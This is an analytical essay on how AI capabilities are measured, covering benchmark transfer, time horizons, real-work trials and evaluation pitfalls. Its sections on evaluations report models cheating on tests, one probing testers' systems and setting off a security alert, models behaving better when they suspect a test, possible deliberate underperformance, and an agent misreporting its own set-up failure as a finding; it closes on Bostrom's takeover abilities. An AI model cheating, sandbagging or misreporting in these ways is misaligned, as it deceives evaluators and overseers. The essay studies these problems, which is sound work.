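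Some of those gains in mathematics may have come mainly from the model learning to give its answers in the form that the test required, using ability it had from the start. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 72% on the same test before any training. In the runs by Yang and colleagues, it began at around 40% and ended between 58% and 66%.

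Yin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward. Training a model on mathematics with an automatic check raised its score on a programming test from 59% to 83% and its win rate in open-ended conversation from 4% to 30%. Training on conversations with a reward model gave almost the same results in mathematics and programming but a win rate of 61%, so conversation improved most when the training rewarded it. However, another language model judged the conversations, and some of the advantage may come from a style that such models rate highly.

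Mathematics and programming are also unusually closely related. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 40,000 mathematics problems and found that it improved at programming but got worse at a set of mainly medical, legal and financial questions. They also examined 18 published models trained with reinforcement learning. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points in others, though the changes in other subjects ranged from a 24-point gain to a 28-point loss. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found even less transfer. Training on mathematics left performance in programming and science about the same, and made the largest models worse at a logic puzzle.

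Cheng and colleagues gave two models the same 48,000 mathematics problems and found that several other abilities moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen3-14B, before and after | Gemma-3-12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| Contest programming | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| Planning | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Use of tools | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
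| Following instructions | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Instruction following fell by seven points in their Qwen run but held steady in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, which used the same base model and the same collection of problems. Small effects in any one of these studies are therefore weak evidence.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that training shifts a model's preferences among strategies, which may explain why training on one task can help or hurt performance on another. Before a Qwen model was trained on mathematics, all 16 of its solutions to one programming question compared pairs of positions directly. After the training, 11 of 16 used binary search, which finds an entry in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the list. Training would therefore help with other tasks that suit the strategies it favours and hurt performance on those that need strategies the model now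 uses less.

These experiments contradict both explanations in their pure form. Training on mathematics helped with programming, so not every ability is separate, but it improved performance on the liar puzzles much less than it should have if there were only one ability. Transfer seems to be large where pre-training has already taught most of the skill, and unreliable elsewhere. But these models are small and their training was short and narrow. The leading developers train on many subjects at once, and the gains from that may carry over more widely.

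### A low level and a slow rate

How far behind a weak area is doesn't determine how fast it improves. Suppose a model's time horizon in one area is 1/64 of its horizon in another, or six doublings behind. If the weaker area's horizon doubles every four months, it will reach the stronger area's present level in two years. If it doubles every 20 months, as self-driving did, it will take ten years. The stronger area will have improved by then, so a weak area can reach the level of a skilled person without ever catching up with the model's best skills.

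Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. On these measures, two separate straight lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up even though its tasks are easy to check, so checkability may not explain everything. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code and a program scores the result. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for its unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. That would fit the contingent explanation, but the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

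Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He projects that models will match human experts in the first half of 2028 on the test of philosophical argument that METR also uses. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. He also cites a *New York Times* quiz in which readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time. He argues that tasks differ in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on the harder-to-check ones but take longer. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

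The legal result is an example of performance that is low but improving quickly. Scores of zero can also hide earlier progress. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) describes one research-reproduction task given to 12 models from a three-year period. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when judged as success or failure, but finer scoring showed steady improvement from years earlier. METR's finding that none of the models' evaluation designs was useful therefore shows that performance was low, but not whether or how fast it is improving.

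Todd's examples are less convincing as a sample of all judgment tasks, because he could include only tasks that someone had found a way to measure. In one example, a benchmark of research taste, a model designs experiments to improve a chosen outcome and scores higher the less computing power it needs. This makes part of research taste checkable, and so easier to train, but it doesn't test whether the outcome was worth improving.

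In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) divides research taste into two parts and bases a forecast on how fast each improves. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, which a laboratory can find out by running them. The other is knowing whether the thing measured has any real value. If both improve by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace of progress, the model predicts that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the date moves to February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption, and measuring it would require a benchmark that can score real value.

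## How test scores compare with performance in real work

An AI model's test scores can be a poor guide to how much of a person's job it can do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Benchmark designers usually set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model matches a person. They also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a particular benchmark.

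METR's software tasks come with self-contained instructions, and a program scores the result. An employee with a similar job might get two vague sentences from a manager, and would have to find out what the manager wanted, what others had already tried and who else depends on the code. Colleagues could answer some of these questions, but they might be busy or disagree. Unlike a failure on a test, a mistake at work can destroy a customer's data, so someone has to check the work before anyone uses it.

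Employers also need a whole piece of work to be right. Suppose a report has to get 20 things right, and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The model would average 95% on a test that marked each thing separately, but only 36% of its reports would be free of mistakes.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best available AI agents to do his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes picking tasks people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. The agents failed all of his tasks, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

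Epoch AI then extended the test to other people's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It scored the results by the criteria it would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning it would be fine to hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

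In November Epoch AI tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An employer who used the index to choose between them would have missed an important difference. With so few tasks, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

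Many of the errors were errors of judgment. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a designer with the same task drew a simple one. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking them to review their drafts would probably not have helped much.

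Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not the level Epoch AI expects of its staff.

The 65% score, like a benchmark score, does not measure how close the models are to automating the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones, and that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it. A person still has to find and fix each mistake, which can take up much of the time the model saved. The benefit can therefore come rather suddenly, once a model's work no longer needs fixing. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily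 work.

Success rates are lower still in paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete online projects from start to finish, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best system's success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The best system in July was Claude Fable 5, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. According to a commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues, 45.6% of failures on this test were work below professional standard, and another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

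### What AI companies measure internally

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well AI does their own staff's work. OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' requests to coding agents. An AI classifier judges whether each session succeeded, and OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain. OpenAI groups the rest by how long it estimates a person would have needed to do the same work.

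OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November post subtitled *The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents finished these tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

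Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Engineers can test much of this code, so ease of checking can't fully explain where agents do well. Perhaps agents struggle with it because it has to run fast on particular hardware and fit into a large private system.

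Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, infers a 75% failure rate from the 25%. But the other 75% also includes tasks that agents completed with some human help, which is common. In an earlier post with the same main title, from September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group. It also said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

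Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The 88% includes both changes that needed only a brief correction and changes that a person largely wrote, so it does not measure how much of the work people did.

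### Checking Naam's comparison

Naam argues that these internal figures contradict the trend in METR's time horizons. He compares horizons at 80% success, and he estimates the METR horizon for each model the companies used from that model's score on Epoch AI's index. His estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

He also estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours by September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

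OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If each of the two groups in the table is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's logistic curve matches October's success rates of 46% and 35% with a slope of 0.46 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, not far from Naam's 12 minutes.

On METR's tests, the best public model's horizon is 27 hours at 50% success and, assuming the usual slope, about 5.4 hours at 80%. By this calculation, the horizon on METR's tests is about 12 times as long as on OpenAI's work at 50% success, and about 20 times as long at 80%. Naam's ratio of 33 is somewhat higher but plausible. His ratio of 133 is much less reliable, because it uses a horizon of 26.7 hours, about five times the 80% horizon that METR's results imply.

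Some of this large gap comes from differences in measurement. METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to it. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, OpenAI will assign the same task a shorter time than METR would. METR also gives the model no human help, whereas OpenAI's researchers can step in at any time. A session in which they do so does not count as an unaided success, even if the agent might have succeeded without them.

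Other differences may make METR's figures too high. A program can pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that its maintainers would reject it. OpenAI's classifier is applied to real sessions, in which a researcher may have complained about poor organisation.

Some real requests are also impossible to fulfil, such as fixing a fault that is in someone else's system. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections his critics raised, and they affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, the impossible tasks shorten its 80% horizon to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, and its 50% horizon to about two-thirds. Nobody has published the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI or Google, so the 33-fold gap can't be read as a 33-fold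 difference in ability.

### METR's trials of developer productivity

An agent that often needs help may still save its user time. METR tried to measure time savings directly in its 2025 paper *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from those projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without the option of using AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to reduce their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had reduced their time by 20%.

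The result comes from developers who knew their code unusually well and used tools from early 2025. METR began a larger trial later that year, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published early results and said it was changing the design. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

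METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they would not want to do without it. The tasks where AI would have saved the most time were therefore the most likely to be missing. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but that the trial could not reliably show by how much.

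OpenAI's researchers clearly value their agents. EconoTimes reports that, in answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them. Such answers may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial misjudged even whether AI had made them faster or slower. The researchers' behavior is better evidence. OpenAI reports that they are asking fewer questions in a main internal channel for technical support, and that one team has stopped holding sessions to help them fix their experiments.

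### The software rewrites

Some projects that engineers completed with AI in 2026 are far larger than anything in METR's tests. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved its roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

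If that team had five people who each worked 2,000 hours a year, even one year of its work would come to 10,000 hours, about 370 times METR's longest horizon. The comparison is not quite fair, because a horizon describes what a model can do alone, whereas engineers supervised both rewrites. Still, the rewrites show that AI can be of considerable use on projects longer than a few days.

Both projects began with a working program, which gave the agents an unusually complete description of what the new one should do. When the agents were unsure how a feature should behave, they could read or run the old code, then compare the two programs' results on the same input. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, also rejects many kinds of faulty code. Hobbyists have used AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October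 2026) similarly attributes their success to software's ability to check the result against the original game.

A reliable check makes a long project much easier. For example, rewriting a program might involve 1,000 separate pieces. If an agent gets each piece right 99% of the time and nobody can spot the mistakes, the chance that the whole program is correct is about 0.004%. If a test can spot every bad piece, an agent that succeeds only half the time can try each one up to ten times and will leave, on average, about one piece for the engineer to finish. In practice it would leave more, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to give the same result, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

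Most jobs don't come with a finished example of the result. Epoch AI, for instance, could not have given its models a correct version of a research article that nobody had written yet. But where there is a good way to check the result, average success rates at OpenAI or Google can seriously understate what AI can do with some supervision. This applies to some harmful tasks too, since someone trying to break into a computer system can usually tell whether an attempt has worked, although a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

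### A fixed delay or a slower rate

AI's performance in real work may trail its test scores by a fixed delay, or it may be improving more slowly than the scores, so that the gap keeps growing. Naam takes the second view, and reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the test-based trend predicts.

OpenAI's success rates for March and October give some idea of which is right. Fitting the same curve to both months produces these rough estimates:

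| Horizon on OpenAI's work | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

On METR's tests, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August. The horizon for work at OpenAI was therefore about 12 months behind the test horizon in March 2026 and about 14 months behind in October. These estimates are rough, so both gaps are consistent with a fixed delay of a little over a year.

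The 80% horizon seems to fit a slower rate better, which supports Naam. But it is much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to calculate it, and small errors change it a lot. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimate would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If they now assign harder tasks, the figures understate how much the agents have improved.

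So far, AI may have improved about as fast on freelance projects as on METR's software tasks, though from a much lower level. Success on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months. If success falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, that rise corresponds to a time horizon that doubles about every 2.7 months. If success falls more steeply, with a slope of 1, the doubling time is 4.5 months. METR's figure for its own tasks is 3.6 months, which lies between these estimates.

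About a year after AI can do a kind of test task, it most likely succeeds at comparable real work about half the time. It may take considerably longer to become reliable, but that is less certain, because impossible tasks and changes in what researchers delegate could produce the same pattern.

OpenAI could settle much of this by saving a sample of real requests, with the files and messages the agent had at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. Researchers who know the projects would time themselves on some of the tasks, mark those that nobody could do, and judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If October's agents succeeded at 95% of the possible 15-minute tasks from March, the slow growth of the 80% horizon would mostly reflect a change in the tasks. If they still failed at one in five, reliability at work would be improving more slowly than test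 scores.

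## Why passing and failing a test are unequal evidence

An agent may fail at a task because of a limit of the model or because of how people ran it, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A success is less ambiguous. If a model breaks into a simulated computer network within the rules of the test, it can do so under those conditions, however often it failed before.

This makes it hard to show that a model is safe. Successes set a lower bound on what a model can do, but an assurance of safety needs an upper bound, which has to come from failures. In June 2026, METR could not get the quick upper bound on Claude Mythos 5 that it had hoped its hardest software tasks would provide. It concluded that it would need more such tasks to set a bound by testing alone.

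Some passes are worth less than they seem, though, and some failures are worth more.

### Raising a score without a new base model

After pre-training produces a base model, several steps that take less compute can raise its scores, and the simplest is to change the prompt. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems, and an OpenAI model went from 18% correct to 79%. Someone who had tested that model without those words would have badly underrated it. The words gain little today because reasoning models work through problems by default.

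Tools can also raise a model's score. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its model o4-mini scored 92.7% on a mathematics competition by itself and 99.5% when it could run Python code. Further training can raise scores much more. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained a small model on liar puzzles until it solved almost all of them. It is debatable whether that much training reveals an ability the model already had or creates a new one.

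The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much extra computing power and extra attempts improve models' test results. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The token limit for each run was between 5 million and 30 million, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The first column of gains shows the improvement from the usual published token budget to the larger one, and the second shows the improvement from a model's first answer to its best result. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

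| Benchmark | Subject | Larger budget | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Hard mathematics | +11.7 | +6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | +11.9 | +17.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | +1.3 | +10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | +0.3 | +14.4 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains from a larger token budget on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose little with more tokens, partly because testers already allow up to about 16 million. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A test that keeps the same small budget may therefore underestimate each new model's capability by more than it did the last one's.

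### Ten tries at one task

If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try, its chance of getting at least one correct answer in ten tries is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who allows one try will therefore usually record a failure, even though a user who allows ten will usually get a correct answer.

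The user also has to recognise the correct answer among the ten. Someone who can't tell them apart and picks one at random is back to a 20% chance of being right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each one was right, and 9.3 points when it was not. Even the lower figure reflects generous scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that found a correct answer kept it.

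The tries must also be independent, and often they aren't, as in METR's tests of GPT-5. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of success per try on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate per try is still 20%, but ten tries at each task raise it only to about 50%. A hacker using the model who knows at once whether an attack has worked can benefit from repeated tries only against targets the model has some chance of breaking into.

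### Passes that overstate ability

Contamination happens when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where many benchmarks are published and discussed. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Kearns cites studies in which scores shifted drastically when researchers paraphrased a question or changed the names in an arithmetic problem, though neither change should make a problem harder.

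*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of contamination by comparing models' scores on GSM8k, a widely used public problem set, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8k problems tended to show larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised them. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this. Even the worst-affected models could still solve many problems they had never seen, so contamination was a reason to discount their scores by only a few points.

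A model can also pass by getting around the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Some models instead searched the internet for the solution or probed the test software for a leaked answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports cheating rates for five models over 475 runs each, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models afterwards was little help, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. Its American counterpart, CAISI, built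 a tool to search old test transcripts for the same behaviour.

Cheating can make a test result almost meaningless. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR usually counts such runs as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. According to R&D World, counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that excluding them discards data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

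The usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring the intended skill, but it may be too harsh, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. Cheating can also require considerable skill. AISI once set up a test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. One model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. That run is a failure under the test's rules, but it is better evidence about dangerous ability than many passes.

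Developers can also game scores. Kearns cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes.

### Bought skill and the ability to learn

A system that passes a test of new questions without cheating may still do badly on other tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knows and how much practice it gets.

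Suppose two models start with the same knowledge and both score 98% on the liar puzzles, one after 5,000 practice puzzles and the other after five. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent, and it is more likely to do well on a kind of puzzle new to both. The model that Yang and colleagues trained seems to resemble the first, since practice on mathematics problems helped it only a little with the puzzles.

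Chollet designed a test called ARC to make it harder to gain skill through training alone. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with about 170 times as much computing power. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, which may account for part of its score.

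The distinction matters less when the worry is the tested task itself. A model that learned to break into networks from a million practice runs can still do so. Chollet's measure is more useful for predicting what the model will do when defenders change something the practice runs did not cover.

### When a model suspects a test

AI models are increasingly able to behave differently when tested, as people can in an exam. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 recognised evaluations at a significant rate and did not always put this into words. Developers therefore can't find every case by reading the model's written reasoning.

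For Anthropic's November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the report contains little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

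One small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) in a situation designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If the rate were 7% in a safety test and 34% in ordinary use, the test would understate the problem almost fivefold. The size of the effect could be very different elsewhere, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and used one environment, chosen because it had seemed the most telling.

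Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them what the test was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model might, for example, mistake a restriction for a puzzle to solve when the testers wanted to see whether it would stop.

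A model may behave better in a test than it ordinarily does, or it may behave badly because of a misunderstanding that would not arise in ordinary use. These errors run in opposite directions, so adjusting every score the same way would not correct them. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, in which case its failure would not be evidence that it lacked them.

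### When a failure is strong evidence

A failure is informative if a capable model would have been unlikely to fail. A model that succeeds on 20% of tries will fail a single try 80% of the time, so one failure is only weak evidence that it can't do the task. It will fail all of ten independent tries about 11% of the time, and all of twenty about 1% of the time. Repeating one prompt twenty times won't give twenty independent tries, so the tester has to vary the wording, the tools and the approach.

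The tester also has to make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance. One check is whether the score is still rising when the token budget runs out. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. Failures at those limits are little evidence of where the models would have stopped improving.

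Other failures persist even with a larger token budget. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, a 2026 evaluation exercise, a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on Cybench for the models it tested, but brought no meaningful gain on a defensive benchmark where agents search records to investigate an attack. Agents on that benchmark often kept searching after they had missed the key piece of information.

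*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes agents that failed with most of their token budget unused. Each had 5 million tokens to produce a cheap way of processing a large dataset, and 39 of the 60 runs ended because the agent marked the task complete. One agent opened a file with millions of entries and saw only the first part, along with a warning that the software had cut the output short. It ignored the warning, concluded that there were 49 entries, and delivered 49 answers with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. More tokens would not have fixed that mistake, but an instruction to check the file's length might have. If a larger budget doesn't improve results, that rules out a shortage of tokens as the cause of failure, but not other causes such as inadequate instructions.

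A weakness that persists across successive models is less likely to be an accident of one model, because the models differ in training data, post-training and quirks. The comparison should use graded scores where possible, because a series of failures can hide steady improvement.

### Two claims about what AI cannot do

Several generations of language models in a row failed at research mathematics in the early 2020s. A popular claim at the time was that such models only recombine text they have seen, and so could never solve a problem that no person had solved. But by later standards, testers had made little effort to elicit what the models could do. They often asked for an immediate answer, without tools or lengthy reasoning. Even in 2024, the first tests on FrontierMath allowed about 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of what McFadyen and colleagues later allowed.

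By late 2026 the claim was false. Levent Alpöge had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it. OpenAI had released hundreds of new results, most of them from a single prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes. Success on an open problem is unusually good evidence because the training data should contain no answer to recall, but someone still has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions in published papers that the keeper of the problem list did not know about.

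Another common claim is that AI can carry out research tasks but can't judge which ideas are new or important, and so can't replace researchers. This claim still held in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a trial in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model, "like previous models", overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited literature that was only loosely relevant.

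METR (2026) reached a compatible conclusion about AI research. It judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

The evidence for this second claim is better than it ever was for the first. The failures come from varied work, including biology, Epoch AI's research tasks and METR's open-ended tasks. Experts spent hours with the model instead of typing one question, and the weakness has persisted across model generations. The elicitation was still imperfect, since the teams in Anthropic's trial reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model. None of the trials tested what would happen if a developer found a good way to reward judgment about novelty during training. The failures are therefore strong evidence about the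 models of late 2026 but much weaker evidence about their successors. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5, but much of that gain may come from faster literature review and data analysis, with little change in judgment.

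## Which abilities dangerous optimisation requires

Language models are still poor judges of which research ideas are new, and they can suggest bad films to people they know little about. These weaknesses limit the danger from AI only if a system would need the abilities it lacks to pursue a goal against human resistance. Several writers and companies have published lists of the abilities they think matter.

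### Published lists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known lists of these abilities in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, he names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so beating the best human hacker would not be enough.

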